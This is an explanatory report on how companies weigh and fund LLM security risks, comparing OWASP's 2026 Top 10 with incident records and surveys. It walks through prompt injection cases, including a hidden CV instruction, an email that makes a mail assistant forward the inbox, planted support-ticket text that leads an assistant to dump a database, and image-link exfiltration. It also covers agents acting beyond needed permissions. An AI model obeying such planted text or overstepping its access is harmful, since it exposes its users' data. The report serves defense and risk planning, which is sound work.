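# How enterprises assess and budget for LLM security risk

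## The risks companies compare, and four ways to measure them

A large language model (LLM) is a model, trained on text, that generates answers, code or actions from the text it receives. Companies use LLMs to draft documents, search internal files, answer customers and operate other software, and each of these uses creates a new way for confidential data to leak or for outsiders to gain access. The chief information security officer (CISO), the executive who owns the security budget, usually decides which risks to spend money on first. The CISO's evidence comes from opinion surveys, breach reports, published exploits, laboratory tests and spending benchmarks, which often conflict. Some of these conflicts are real, but others arise only because two surveys use the same word for different risks, so this section defines the risks first.

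### What companies deploy, and what can go wrong

The simplest deployment is a chatbot that sends employees' questions to a model, usually one run by an outside provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The obvious risk is sensitive information disclosure, which most surveys call data leakage, in which confidential data leaves through an LLM system. For example, an analyst might paste unpublished quarterly results into a chatbot whose provider keeps them. OWASP's *AI Security Overview*, a guide from the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project, notes that the right license and settings can stop a provider from storing or analyzing what customers type. Those settings don't cover tools the company never bought. Shadow AI is employees' use of AI tools that their employer has not approved or cannot see, as when a sales manager uploads the customer list to a free personal account because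 the approved tool is slow.

Another risk is misinformation, which on security lists means false output that looks credible, such as a contract clause that the model made up and a procurement officer then relies on. It is debatable whether this is a security problem. OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications includes misinformation, while OWASP's *AI Security Overview* covers only manipulation by attackers and treats plain error as a separate matter. A company that takes the narrower view will not include misinformation in its security budget.

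An assistant that answers questions from company documents adds a search step, known as retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Software collects the documents, cuts them into pieces and indexes them. When an employee asks a question, the software finds the best-matching pieces and inserts them into the prompt, the text that the model receives. The assistant can then disclose anything in the index, including a salary file that the employee has no right to open. Anyone who can add text to the index can also influence the answers. Corrupting the data that a model learns from or uses to answer questions is called data poisoning. In OWASP's example, a lender's system assesses loan applications using public credit scores, and someone who tampers with the scores causes the lender to make bad loans.

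A customer-facing application exposes the same technology to the public, and some users will try to manipulate it. Prompt injection is input that makes an LLM behave in ways its developer did not intend. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the input, as when a shopper gets a retailer's support bot to confirm a refund that the rules forbid. How much this matters depends on what the application can do. OWASP asks whether a company should be concerned if a user deliberately gets the model to say something that offends that same user.

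In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page, email or document, without needing access to the system. For example, a job candidate could hide a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve them for interview.

The risks are greater with agents, which are LLMs connected to tools, data and credentials so that they can take actions, often over many steps. *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) describes how an agent works. A wrapper program sends the model the user's request and a list of available tools. If the model needs a tool, it replies with a structured call, and the wrapper runs the tool and returns the result to the model without notifying the user. This repeats until the model produces a normal answer. For example, to book a meeting, an agent might call one tool to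 check calendars and another to send the invitation. A tool can also let the agent run any command on the user's computer.

Excessive agency means that an LLM system has more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task needs. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* gives the example of an assistant that summarizes incoming email. The developer picked a plugin that can also send email, so a malicious message can make the assistant search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker. A plugin that can only read email, a login with read-only rights, or a rule that the user must press "send" would each prevent this.

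Supply-chain compromise, in which a model, dataset or plugin is corrupted before a company receives it, can affect any of these deployments. For example, a bank might download a free model for sorting complaints that contains hidden behavior an attacker can trigger later. A company's security responsibilities depend on who runs the model. The supplier of a hosted model is responsible for the model and its servers, but according to the *AI Security Overview*, the customer is still responsible for securing its prompts, retrieved data, tool permissions and monitoring. A company that runs a downloaded model must also verify the file and patch the servers, and one that trains or adapts a model is responsible for the training data as well.

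### Why prompt injection has no complete fix

The term "prompt injection" resembles "SQL injection," an attack that security staff have known for nearly thirty years. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. A careless website builds its query by pasting a visitor's input into a command, so a visitor who types a fragment of SQL into the name field can make the database run it, and perhaps read or change everything stored there. Parameterized queries prevent this. The program fixes the command first and passes the visitor's input separately as a value, which the database never interprets as an instruction.

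LLMs have no equivalent. David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains why in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the NCSC published on December 8, 2025. The developer's instructions and the untrusted content go into one prompt, and the model processes all of it the same way, by predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). The model has no built-in boundary between the instruction to score a CV and the candidate's hidden line.

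Developers can train a model to prioritize instructions, mark untrusted passages as data, or scan those passages with a detector. David C acknowledges that these techniques make attacks harder, but they all impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that doesn't have one. Filters for known phrases are the weakest because an attacker can reword a request endlessly.

This does not prove that a fix is impossible, and David C claims only a "good chance" that prompt injection will never be mitigated in the way that SQL injection can be. In July 2026 Rescorla wrote that no one knows how to secure agents completely, and that current best practice is to assume the model will misbehave and limit the damage. In June 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a mathematical proof that extends Kurt Gödel's logic to AI. NIST (2026) presents the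 proof as support for continuously monitoring and updating AI systems.

David C recommends thinking of the LLM as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its privileges for them. Programmers can fix the ordinary kind, but with an LLM they have to limit what the model can do, using conventional code that does not depend on the model's judgment. One rule of thumb in the statement is that an LLM's privileges should drop to those of whichever party's text it is processing. An assistant reading a stranger's email would then have only the privileges the company would give that stranger. David C warns buyers about products that claim to "stop" prompt injection, and tells risk owners that some risk will remain. If the company cannot tolerate the remaining risk, the system may be a poor use for an LLM.

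An attacker can steal data by indirect injection only if three conditions hold together: the attacker's text reaches the model, the model or a connected agent can reach sensitive data, and the system can send data out. OWASP's overview calls this combination the "lethal trifecta" and credits the developer Simon Willison's work on it. If leakage is the only worry and the system has no way to send anything to an attacker, OWASP says the company can leave the threat untreated. But a system can easily meet the third condition by accident. For example, a model that displays an image from a web link can put stolen data into the link's address, and the attacker's server receives the data when the image loads.

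David C also worries about timing. SQL injection peaked around 2010, when databases were a core part of many websites but most sites did not yet have defenses. A decade of compromises and leaks led to better defaults. Companies are now building LLMs into most applications, and a similar wave of breaches may follow.

### Attacks on AI and attacks that use AI

Prompt injection is an attack on AI because it targets a company's own model, AI application or agent. In an AI-enabled attack, the attacker uses AI as a tool, and the target can be anything, including a company that has never deployed a model. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a report from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes a case from February 2026 in which an attacker with little skill used several commercial AI services in a widespread campaign. The attacker reportedly got into devices using credentials stolen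 in earlier incidents. The devices had weak passwords and no multi-factor authentication. The remedy, a second login factor, is not an AI product and would not appear in an AI budget.

Budgets should also separate security for AI, which is spending that protects AI systems, from AI for security, which is spending on AI tools that protect everything else, such as software that analyzes network traffic for signs of intrusion. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, a preliminary NIST draft (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), divides the subject into Secure (protecting AI systems), Defend (using AI for defense) and Thwart (resisting AI-enabled attacks). NIST draws these areas as overlapping circles. For example, an agent that sorts security alerts is AI for security, but it also needs protection because an attacker can target it with prompt injection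 like any other agent.

Surveys often group different risks and types of spending under one label. Answers to a question about "AI threats" combine a finance director's fear of a deepfaked phone call with an engineer's fear of a document assistant leaking data, and a rise in "AI security" spending may consist largely of AI tools for the security team. Official vocabulary is also unsettled. On November 9, 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on AI, focused on agents, and is taking comments until December 18.

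### From a risk to a budget line

Most large organizations keep a risk register, a list with one row for each thing that could go wrong. The NIST template in *Prioritizing Cybersecurity Risk for Enterprise Risk Management* (Quinn, Ivy et al., 2025) has columns for each risk's description, likelihood, impact, exposure (loss multiplied by probability) and priority. It also has columns for the planned response, the cost of that response, the risk's owner and the progress made so far.

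One example is a ransomware attack that exploits a known web-server flaw and disables the corporate financial reporting system. The likelihood is 90 percent and the impact $3.25 million to $4.0 million, so the exposure is about $2.9 million to $3.6 million. Isolating networks, diversifying backups and patching would cost $1.3 million to $1.9 million, which is less than the exposure and gives a finance department a reason to fund them.

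Now put the mail assistant in the register. The description is easy: a stranger's email makes the assistant forward confidential messages. The owner is whoever answers for the loss, which may be the business unit whose data is at stake even when a cloud provider operates the software. The control is a read-only login, plus human approval for anything the assistant wants to send. The funding request should include maintenance and labor as well as the purchase, and where the price is uncertain Quinn and colleagues suggest weighting an optimistic estimate O, a most likely one M and a pessimistic one P:

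(O + 4M + P) / 6

With invented estimates of $60,000, $100,000 and $200,000, the request comes to $110,000.

The hard part is estimating the likelihood. Suppose a successful theft would cost $2 million. At a 1 percent chance per year, the exposure is $20,000 and the control looks like a waste of money; at 20 percent, the exposure is $400,000 and the control looks cheap. Few companies have run such an assistant long enough to know which figure is closer. The factors OWASP lists include the attacker's access and motive, the number of potential attackers, the system's susceptibility, and data on past incidents and attempts. For a new kind of system, these can easily suggest different likelihoods. Because no control removes prompt injection entirely, the fair comparison is between the control's cost and the exposure it removes.

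A company can mitigate a risk, transfer it, for example to an insurer, avoid it by not building the system, or accept it. Quinn and colleagues note that leaders may give a smaller risk the highest priority because they also weigh factors such as reputation, and that money may run out before it reaches lower-priority risks. A risk owner without funds can use the risk scenario to support a supplemental request. An owner who does nothing has still accepted the risk, perhaps without the knowledge of the other people it affects. Under the draft guidance in *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), technology risk registers feed into the risk profile of the whole enterprise, where senior leaders weigh the risk of an assistant leaking data against the company's other risks.

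### Four measures of the same risk

A CISO who needs a likelihood, or simply an order of priority, can draw on four kinds of evidence:

1. What people fear, as surveys and expert votes report it.
2. What has been recorded, in breach reports, incident databases and disclosed exploits.
3. What tests show is possible, when researchers attack systems on purpose.
4. What companies pay for, in budgets, deployed controls, contracts and insurance.

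The four measures can rank the same risk very differently. Prompt injection came first in the list OWASP published in August 2026, although few incidents have been recorded. SC Media reports that it may rank high because companies put so much work into mitigating it. This explanation, the defense effect, may well be right. But the count would also be low if victims failed to notice attacks or attackers had easier ways in, and we can't determine the cause from the count alone. By contrast, Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports OWASP's finding that practitioners' perception of sensitive information disclosure closely matches the incident evidence.

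Test results look more solid than either, but they measure something narrower. An attack success rate is the share of attack attempts in a test that achieve the attacker's goal. It doesn't measure how often anyone will try, and it applies to one model version in one configuration against the attacks that the testers chose. Even a 1% success rate could be ruinous for an agent with payment credentials, because an attacker can keep trying. A 50% rate may do little harm if the assistant can't reach anything sensitive or act on anything.

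Spending shows what a company does, since paying for a control means giving up something else, but it measures concern imperfectly. A filter that scans prompts comes with an invoice, so it shows up in budget surveys. Giving the mail assistant a read-only login may take an engineer an afternoon and doesn't show up in those surveys, although of the two controls, only the login makes the assistant unable to forward the inbox.

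## The OWASP Top 10 of 2026: the practitioners' vote against the incident record

OWASP's volunteers publish free guidance on software security. Their best-known list, the OWASP Top 10, covers web applications. The Top 10 for LLM Applications uses the same format for software that contains an LLM, but the security company CrowdStrike points out that it covers different risks. The web list includes injection flaws and gaps in access control, while the LLM list includes how models behave and which tools they can call.

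For the 2026 edition, OWASP asked practitioners to rank the risks, as it always had, and then compared their vote with thousands of records of flaws and failures. The vote differed sharply from the records on prompt injection and misinformation.

### How experts made the list, and how companies use it

Trend Micro's *What are the OWASP Top 10 risks for LLMs?* dates version 0.5 to May 2023, version 1.1 to October 2023 and the 2025 edition to November 2024. All three came from expert judgment, and the software security company ReversingLabs says hundreds of practitioners weighed in on what mattered most. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, said the risks were purely theoretical when the group wrote the first version, so it had hardly any incidents to consult. The project has since grown to more than 600 contributors in 18 countries, according to *Securing the LLM Stack* (2026), an IEEE notice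 for an engineers' briefing.

A vote like this draws on experience that no public database holds, such as what consultants see inside their clients' systems. But the contributors are volunteers who don't represent companies in general, and some people around the project have a commercial interest. Wilson is chief AI and product officer at Exabeam, a security company. Constantin (2026), in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is*, advises reading Wilson's column about the new list with both roles in mind. When OWASP (2026) announced the edition to the press, it also welcomed four new sponsors, including WitnessAI, which sells security for AI. The ranking may still be right, but it should have been checked against outside data sooner.

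Companies use the list to test AI deployments, define controls and document risk for auditors and boards, according to CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI*. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* notes that each entry includes attack scenarios and mitigations. For example, a penetration tester, whom the company pays to attack its systems, shows that a stranger's email can trick the mail assistant into forwarding confidential messages. The tester reports the problem under the entry's identifier, LLM03:2026 (excessive agency). The security team finds a mitigation in that entry, minimizing the tool's permissions, and records the identifier beside the control in the risk register, where an auditor can check one against the other. The 2026 edition also has an appendix that maps the ten risks to nine outside frameworks, which SC Media says should help organizations fit LLM security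 into their existing risk programs.

The identifiers are ambiguous without the year. LLM06 meant excessive agency in 2025 and means unbounded consumption in 2026, so "LLM06" in a supplier questionnaire could refer to either risk. The company Respan warns that the reshuffle causes practical problems for similar reasons. For a while it was also hard to tell which edition was current. *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* (Eric, 2026), a post on a Taiwanese technology forum, reported that on August 5 OWASP's main page for the list still presented the 2025 edition as the latest, two days after the 2026 edition had appeared elsewhere on the site.

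### The 2026 ranking beside the 2025 one

OWASP (2026) dates the new edition August 3, 2026. Citadelo counts 122 pages, up from 46 in the previous edition. Only the top two entries kept their places.

| 2026 | 2025 | Risk | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Prompt injection | Input makes the model behave in ways its developer did not intend |
| 2 | 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | Confidential data leaves through the system |
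| 3 | 6 | Excessive agency | The system has more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task needs |
| 4 | 3 | Supply chain | A model, dataset or component arrives corrupted |
| 5 | 4 | Data and model poisoning | Someone tampers with the data a model learns from or consults |
| 6 | 10 | Unbounded consumption | Requests run up huge costs or exhaust capacity |
| 7 | 9 | Misinformation | Credible false output drives a decision or an action |
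| 8 | 7 | Hidden context exposure (in 2025, system prompt leakage) | Outsiders learn the instructions and tool descriptions the model receives |
| 9 | 8 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | The search index behind an assistant leaks or misleads |
| 10 | 5 | Improper output handling | Other software runs or displays model output without checking it |

Agents account for much of the movement. Jeremy London of Keeper Security told ReversingLabs that when the list began, most LLM applications were simple chat interfaces or single-step tools. By 2026, agents that had memory and file access and performed multi-step tasks had become the norm.

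They also help explain the rise of unbounded consumption. Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security described how one user request can set off extended reasoning, queries to outside services, code execution and repeated retries, which may add up to hundreds of operations. The company pays for all of them, at almost no expense to the attacker. Limiting the number of requests does little when a single one can be this expensive, so OWASP now recommends spending caps and token limits. The loss appears on the company's cloud bill, which makes this one of the easier entries to price.

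A risk can fall in the ranking without shrinking. Improper output handling dropped five places even though OWASP widened the entry to include, for example, data leaks through programs that automatically fetch links in a model's answer. Advait Patel, a cloud security engineer who created another OWASP project, told ReversingLabs that it dropped because everything above it became more urgent. The new rank is therefore not a good reason to cut the budget for checking model output.

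### What OWASP counted, and how it weighted the count

The fullest account of the method comes from ReversingLabs and from *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) by Invicti, which sells application security testing. OWASP's team collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI, then built automated classifiers to sort them by type of risk. The classifiers sorted 6,639 records, or 86 percent, and the other 1,075 had too little detail. In the ranking, OWASP gave the practitioners' vote three-quarters of the weight and the records one-quarter.

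The project leaders deliberately kept the data's weight low because they see the list as a product of consensus and worried that a single noisy year of data could override it. They say a weight of a quarter is enough to shift an entry "by a tier" where perception and evidence are far apart.

Another reason for caution is that Invicti calls all 7,714 records "incidents," but a vulnerability record describes a flaw that someone found and reported, possibly before any attacker used it. A harm record describes an event, such as a chatbot giving a customer false advice, and there may be no flaw behind it that anyone could patch. If researchers report forty flaws in search indexes and nobody exploits them, the count rises by forty without any losses, while a single harm record could represent a loss of millions.

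A company also can't turn the 6,639 records into likelihoods for a risk register without knowing how many LLM systems were in use and for how long. And the 1,075 records that OWASP left out may not be typical. Records with little detail are more likely to include what happened (customer data leaked) than how it happened, so leaving them out could remove more prompt injections than leaks.

### Where the vote and the records disagree

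Sensitive information disclosure came out about the same in the practitioners' vote and the incident record. Infosecurity Magazine describes the typical case as a user accidentally entering personal data, financial data or credentials, which the model later exposes to someone else. Many jurisdictions require companies to report lost personal data, which may be partly why the public record of these incidents is relatively good.

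According to Invicti, misinformation has the widest gap on the list, with practitioners voting it near the bottom and the incident records placing it near the top. OWASP's explanation is that other software now acts on what models write, so "a wrong answer turns into a wrong action." In Invicti's example, a developer asks an assistant to review a codebase and file tickets for anything broken. The model invents a vulnerability and marks it critical, and an on-call engineer spends three hours looking for it. An agent that could change production systems might do much more damage.

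Invicti concludes that many teams judge misinformation by how people used LLMs in the past, and that even seventh place is probably too low. That may be right, but voters who don't count errors nobody caused on purpose as a security problem would rank misinformation low however well they knew that models make things up. A database of AI harms includes those errors too. Patel similarly argues that the vote shows what practitioners worry about and the data shows what has caused harm. Much of the data comes from vulnerability databases, so it is a weaker record of harm than he suggests, but he is right that the vote and the data measure different things. For a CISO, the records are a reason to make sure that someone in the company owns the risk of false output, whichever budget pays for it.

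Practitioners voted prompt injection first, but it would not have made the top ten on the incident records alone.

### Why prompt injection stayed first

A quarter of the weight sounds like enough to knock a risk off the top when the records put it that low. Suppose that prompt injection came twelfth in the records, that disclosure came second on both measures, and that OWASP simply averaged the ranks, with the lowest number winning:

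Prompt injection: 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 12 = 3.75

Sensitive information disclosure: 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 2.00

Disclosure easily beats prompt injection, and the exact ranks hardly matter. Even if prompt injection ranked eleventh in the incident records, the best place outside the top ten, it would score 3.50, and disclosure would beat it by ranking seventh or higher there. The published list puts prompt injection first, so OWASP can't have averaged the ranks this way.

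It could have averaged scores, which preserve the size of a lead. If prompt injection got 95 points out of 100 in the vote and 10 in the records, and disclosure got 70 in both, prompt injection would win by 73.75 to 70 with the vote weighted at 75%. If disclosure got 75 in both, it would win instead. The top of the list would therefore depend on how far ahead prompt injection was in the vote, which a ranking does not show.

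The editors may instead have used judgment. ReversingLabs describes shifts "by a tier" and gives no formula, and Invicti names OWASP's explanation for the low count as the main reason that prompt injection kept first place. If so, the explanation itself affected the ranking. Misinformation seems to have been treated differently. If it came ninth in the vote and second in the records (invented ranks that fit the descriptions), a weighted average with no adjustment would give 7.25, close to its actual seventh place. The records would then have counted in full for misinformation but been partly discounted for prompt injection. That can be justified only if the explanation is correct.

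### The defense effect and its rivals

OWASP attributes the low count of injection incidents to what it calls the defense effect. "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database," according to its report, as quoted by Infosecurity Magazine. Invicti goes further, saying that low counts mean the defenses are working. At least four other explanations could account for the same low count, and they lead to different predictions about other data.

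If defenses are keeping the number down, companies with weak defenses should suffer noticeably more injections than companies with strong ones, and the logs of well-defended companies should show many blocked attempts. Defenses surely have some effect, but it is harder to believe that they alone could keep the most feared risk out of the top ten. Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injection techniques faster than models are learning to detect them, which suggests that defenses don't stop nearly all attacks. Companies also work hard to prevent data leakage, yet it still appears prominently in the records. Excessive agency would be unlikely to rank third if most companies limited what a model can reach after a successful injection, though such limits might explain why some injections do no damage and go unreported.

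Under-reporting could also explain the low rank of prompt injection, but because it affects every entry, victims would have to miss or conceal injections more often than other failures. They might well miss them, because an assistant that forwards an inbox to a stranger uses its own valid login, and the log shows an authorized user sending mail. If under-reporting is the explanation, careful investigations should find injections that companies had overlooked, and a legal duty to report should raise the count.

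Europe has just introduced such a duty, though it will test only part of this. Since September 11, 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has given manufacturers 24 hours to warn their national response team about a vulnerability that attackers are exploiting. Constantin points out that the law governs products, not how companies deploy agents. A vendor must report an exploited flaw in its assistant, but the duty does not cover a customer who connected a sound assistant to too many mailboxes.

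The low count could also come from the way people file incidents. Prompt injection can cause disclosure, so one attack can involve both. If a hidden instruction makes an assistant leak a contract, the person who writes the record may describe only the leak. OWASP's diagram of the ten risks, which Eric describes, arranges them in rings, and an attack moves inward from entry points through amplifiers to final impacts at the center. A classifier that gives each record one label will tend to miss the entry point when the record mostly describes the impact. If this explanation is right, a second reading would show that many records now under disclosure or excessive agency began with an injection.

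Some injections may never enter a vulnerability database, because these databases exist largely to tell customers what to patch, and customers have nothing to install when a provider fixes a model that it hosts itself. Some flaws in hosted products do get a public identifier. Microsoft assigned one to EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw through which an email could extract data from its Copilot assistant. If many others go unrecorded, the recorded injections should cluster in software that customers install, such as coding tools, and researchers' own write-ups should describe many more flaws in hosted assistants than the databases contain.

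Finally, attackers may not be trying very hard. The attacker in the GAO's February 2026 case got into devices with stolen credentials and weak passwords, without needing to fool a victim's model. If attackers have little interest, there should be few attempts anywhere, even against companies with no defenses, and logs should contain few attacks to block. The count should also climb once agents control enough money or data to be worth attacking. David C fears something similar when he compares the present with the years before SQL injection peaked.

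Several of these explanations are probably true at once. Filing by consequence looks like the strongest, because it follows from how the categories overlap and requires no assumption about how good anyone's defenses are. OWASP could easily test it by labeling every record twice, once by cause and once by consequence, and counting again.

The distinction between the defense effect and low attacker interest matters most for a budget. Under the defense effect, a company that cuts its spending on injection defenses should expect losses soon. If attackers aren't trying, the same cut causes no losses this year but possibly large ones later. A CISO can get some idea of which explanation is closer to the truth from the number of injection attempts the company's own filters have blocked, though a filter can't log attempts it fails to recognize.

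### The argument over excessive agency

Excessive agency has risen from eighth in version 1.1 to sixth in the 2025 edition and third in the current one. HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*, a guide from a company that teaches hacking, attributes the latest rise to agents causing damage in production. Michael Bargury, co-founder of the project sponsor Zenity, says expert judgment and the incident record agree most clearly on this entry. Invicti says the same, but elsewhere in the same article it calls disclosure the only entry on which the two fully agree.

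According to NTTデータ先端技術's *なぜ今、OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026を読むべきか 第2回* (2026), a column from a Japanese IT company, OWASP added nothing special to the entry's text, and the entry ranks higher because a risk people had already described has now appeared in practice. Most of the new material on agents went into the prompt injection entry. In one example there, an attacker plants text in a support ticket or feedback form, which anyone can write to but the company's staff trust. An employee's AI assistant reads the text and uses the employee's credentials to copy code repositories or dump a database that the attacker could not have opened directly.

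An attack like this combines prompt injection and excessive agency, and the overlap makes the agreement between the vote and the record a little less impressive. After almost any accident with an agent, someone can argue that the agent had more permissions than it needed, so many records will fall under excessive agency. Voters also read the same news about agents that ends up in the databases, so the two measures are not fully independent.

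Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, objects to the ranking for a different reason. He told ReversingLabs that a system can repair itself only if its AI has enough agency to do the repairs, and that limiting this agency for safety leaves the system less able to find and close its own security gaps. "The cure for excessive agency is more agency," he said, "pointed at the right thing." He expects companies to respond to the list by adding approval steps and policy engines, which he thinks can't work well because an agent generates its behavior afresh on every run, and nobody can approve behavior that doesn't exist yet. He would rather build systems that detect failures quickly, find the cause and adapt.

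This argument is mostly about the remedy. Maccherone doesn't show that agents with broad permissions cause less damage than OWASP thinks. By OWASP's definition, too, agency is excessive only when it goes beyond what the task needs, and an agent that repairs software needs permission to change it. But the definition is easier to apply to some agents than to others. A program that summarizes email clearly doesn't need to send any. It is much less clear what an agent will need to keep a service running, and if a company grants too few permissions, the agent won't work.

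Fast feedback helps with mistakes that a company can undo. If an agent changes a setting and the service slows down, the system can detect the problem and restore the setting. But it can't recall a leaked customer list, or a payment once the money has been transferred elsewhere. Limiting such actions in advance is the better control, even if it slows the agent down.

### Building for a model that will be fooled

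OWASP's main advice in the new edition is to "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled" and to build the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when the model is fooled. Wilson told ReversingLabs that when the list began, prompt injection seemed comparable to SQL injection, which careful developers could largely avoid. He now considers prompt injection unavoidable.

Wilson's recommendations, as Constantin summarizes them, are ordinary. Agents should get read-only tools instead of general connectors, and should make requests under the identity of the user they serve, with only that user's access. A separate checkpoint between the model and whatever it controls should enforce the company's rules, and a person should approve anything that is hard to reverse. In the support ticket attack, a read-only tool would stop the assistant from altering the database, but not from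 reading the planted instruction or treating it as legitimate. Keeping the database's contents from leaking would require a further limit on what the employee's login can reach or where the assistant can send data.

Based on this list, Dave Hayes, a vice president at FusionAuth, would move money from defending the model's inputs to restricting what a fooled model or agent can access. Permissions can be exact even when the model is unpredictable, so an agent with access to one record can lose only that record. FusionAuth sells identity and access software, so the advice suits its business, but it matches what the NCSC's David C recommends from outside the industry. The advice also makes sense under every explanation for the low injection count except that attackers will stay uninterested in injection, and even then the same limits would reduce the damage from an agent's own mistakes.

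In Eric's reading of the diagram, attacks run from the outer ring to the center, but defenders start planning at the center. They decide which final impact the company could least bear, then work outward to the controls that would prevent it. A hospital might start with the disclosure of patient records and a small software company with an unlimited cloud bill, regardless of how those risks rank.

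It is less certain how many of the ten entries containment addresses. The project leaders say it runs through all of them. Eric reviewed the mitigations and found that those for six entries consist mainly of least privilege, authorization outside the model, and checks where other software uses the output. Data poisoning fits only partly, because most of its mitigations concern how data is handled before any user makes a request. A company that downloads a model still has to verify where it came from. An agent with the right permissions can still run up a bill within them, and a read-only assistant can still give a confident wrong answer to someone who acts on it.

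## What security leaders say worries them most

Practitioners who vote on OWASP's list put prompt injection first, while security leaders who answer general surveys tend to put data leakage first. Prompt injection ranks low in the few surveys that offer it as an answer. Some of the difference reflects disagreement about priorities, but much of it arises because pollsters ask different questions. One asks what leaders fear, another what they feel unready for, and another what has already happened to them.

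*The State of Cloud and AI for Financial Services 2026* (2026), a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, has the most detailed answers. The consulting firm PwC's annual survey, *2027 Global Digital Trust Insights* (2026), has the largest sample. Proofpoint (2026), which sells email and data security, polled only CISOs. Its earlier report, *The State of AI Security 2025* (2025), covers a smaller American group. The research firm Gartner (2025) asked leaders which attacks their organizations had experienced.

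| Survey and who paid | Who answered, and when | Subject of the question | Leading answer | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance; Anjuna | 340 professionals in financial services, January to March 2026 | The three greatest security risks when using AI | Leakage of sensitive data, 61% | 19%, joint sixth of 14 |
| PwC; itself | 3,934 leaders in 71 countries, May to July 2026 (only security leaders for this question) | Threats the organization is least prepared to address | Attacks targeting AI systems, 50% | No separate figure |
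| Proofpoint, 2026; itself | 1,600 CISOs in 16 countries, May 2026 | Whether generative AI is a security risk | Yes, 78% | No separate figure |
| Proofpoint, 2025; itself | 275 US leaders, August and September 2025 | AI incidents most likely in the next 12 months | Data leakage through AI tools, 50% | One of nine options, below the top three |
| Gartner; itself | 302 cybersecurity leaders, March to May 2025 | Attacks experienced in the past 12 months | Deepfake attacks, 62% | 32%, for attacks using an AI application's prompt |

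### Leakage and prompt injection on the same list

The Alliance's 340 responses came from individuals, so several may work at the same bank. It recruited respondents through its members, partner organizations and industry events. The invitation, headed *State of Cloud and AI for Financial Services*, offered a ten-minute anonymous questionnaire and a prize draw for gift cards. People who answer such an invitation are probably more interested in the subject than the average bank employee, and the Alliance advises reading the results as "directional indicators."

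Respondents could name three risks:

| Risk when using AI | Share naming it |
|---|---|
| Leakage of sensitive data through prompts, files, chat history or other means | 61% |
| Excessive permissions or weak authorization for agents and tools | 33% |
| Unauthorized access or theft through the connectors that fetch documents | 27% |
| Disclosure through the model's behavior, such as leaked training data | 23% |
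| No audit trail or monitoring of what AI does | 23% |
| Exposed credentials or secrets | 19% |
| Prompt injection or jailbreaks causing harmful actions | 19% |
| Social engineering amplified by AI, including deepfakes | 16% |
| Breaches of regulation or policy | 16% |
| AI-driven attacks that evade detection | 12% |
| Data poisoning | 10% |
| Third-party or supply-chain risk from AI providers | 10% |
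| Tampering with tool calls | 9% |
| Model theft | 3% |

Leakage ranked high even after accounting for how many options describe it. Four of the 14 options, or 29 percent, describe data or secrets getting out, and they drew 46 percent of all picks (130 of the 281 percentage points that the shares add up to). Prompt injection, at 19 percent, was close to the average of 20 percent per option.

The wording did lower the count for prompt injection in another way. The option covers prompt injection or jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to break its safety rules) "causing harmful actions." Suppose a bank's security manager worries that a hidden instruction in a loan application will make an assistant send out customer records. The manager could reasonably tick leakage, excessive permissions and document connectors, and have no picks left for the injection that caused the leak. The same overlap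 between causes and consequences may keep injections out of the incident records OWASP counted.

The 14 options also don't include false output, so the survey can't be used to compare misinformation with the other risks. Yet when the Alliance asked what was holding back AI adoption, 45 percent named a lack of trust in AI outputs. Only 10 percent named supply-chain risk as a top AI risk, while 55 percent of the same respondents named third-party and supply-chain attacks as a top risk to their cloud infrastructure, more than named any other cloud risk.

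Proofpoint's 2025 survey used a different list of risks but produced a similar ranking. Data leakage through AI tools came first with 50 percent, followed by shadow AI with 49 percent and "AI-driven insider threats" with 41 percent. Prompt injection was somewhere between 20 and 38 percent. Proofpoint labels the question "select one only," but the nine shares add up to about 300 percent, so respondents evidently chose around three answers each. Half of them therefore put leakage among a few likely incidents, a much weaker claim than Proofpoint's summary that half "say AI tools will cause the next data breach."

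In *State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), from Darktrace, a company that sells threat detection, exposure of sensitive data again leads the worries about AI use, also at 61 percent. Policy violations follow at 56 percent and misuse of AI tools at 51 percent. Darktrace describes all three as ways someone might manipulate a system to get around traditional controls. The Alliance instead interprets its own 61 percent as a fear of what employees do in ordinary use, such as putting customer records into a public LLM to reconcile them. Neither survey's leakage option specified an attacker, so respondents could have had either case in mind.

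Leakage ranked first on three lists, each from a different group, and it also ranks high in OWASP's voting and incident records. This is about as strong as survey evidence gets in this field. Prompt injection's low ranking is much less certain because it depends on one finance survey and one small American sample, and the finance survey listed injection separately from the leaks it causes.

### Worry, readiness and agreement

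When PwC asked security leaders about readiness, half put attacks targeting AI systems among their biggest preparedness gaps, ahead of cloud threats (40 percent), third-party breaches (34 percent) and ransomware (33 percent). These figures measure preparedness rather than danger, and a company can be unprepared for something it doesn't expect to happen soon. In the previous edition, PwC's *New world, new rules*, quantum computing threats came fourth among the threats leaders felt least prepared for, although PwC wrote in the same report that quantum computing wasn't an immediate cyber threat.

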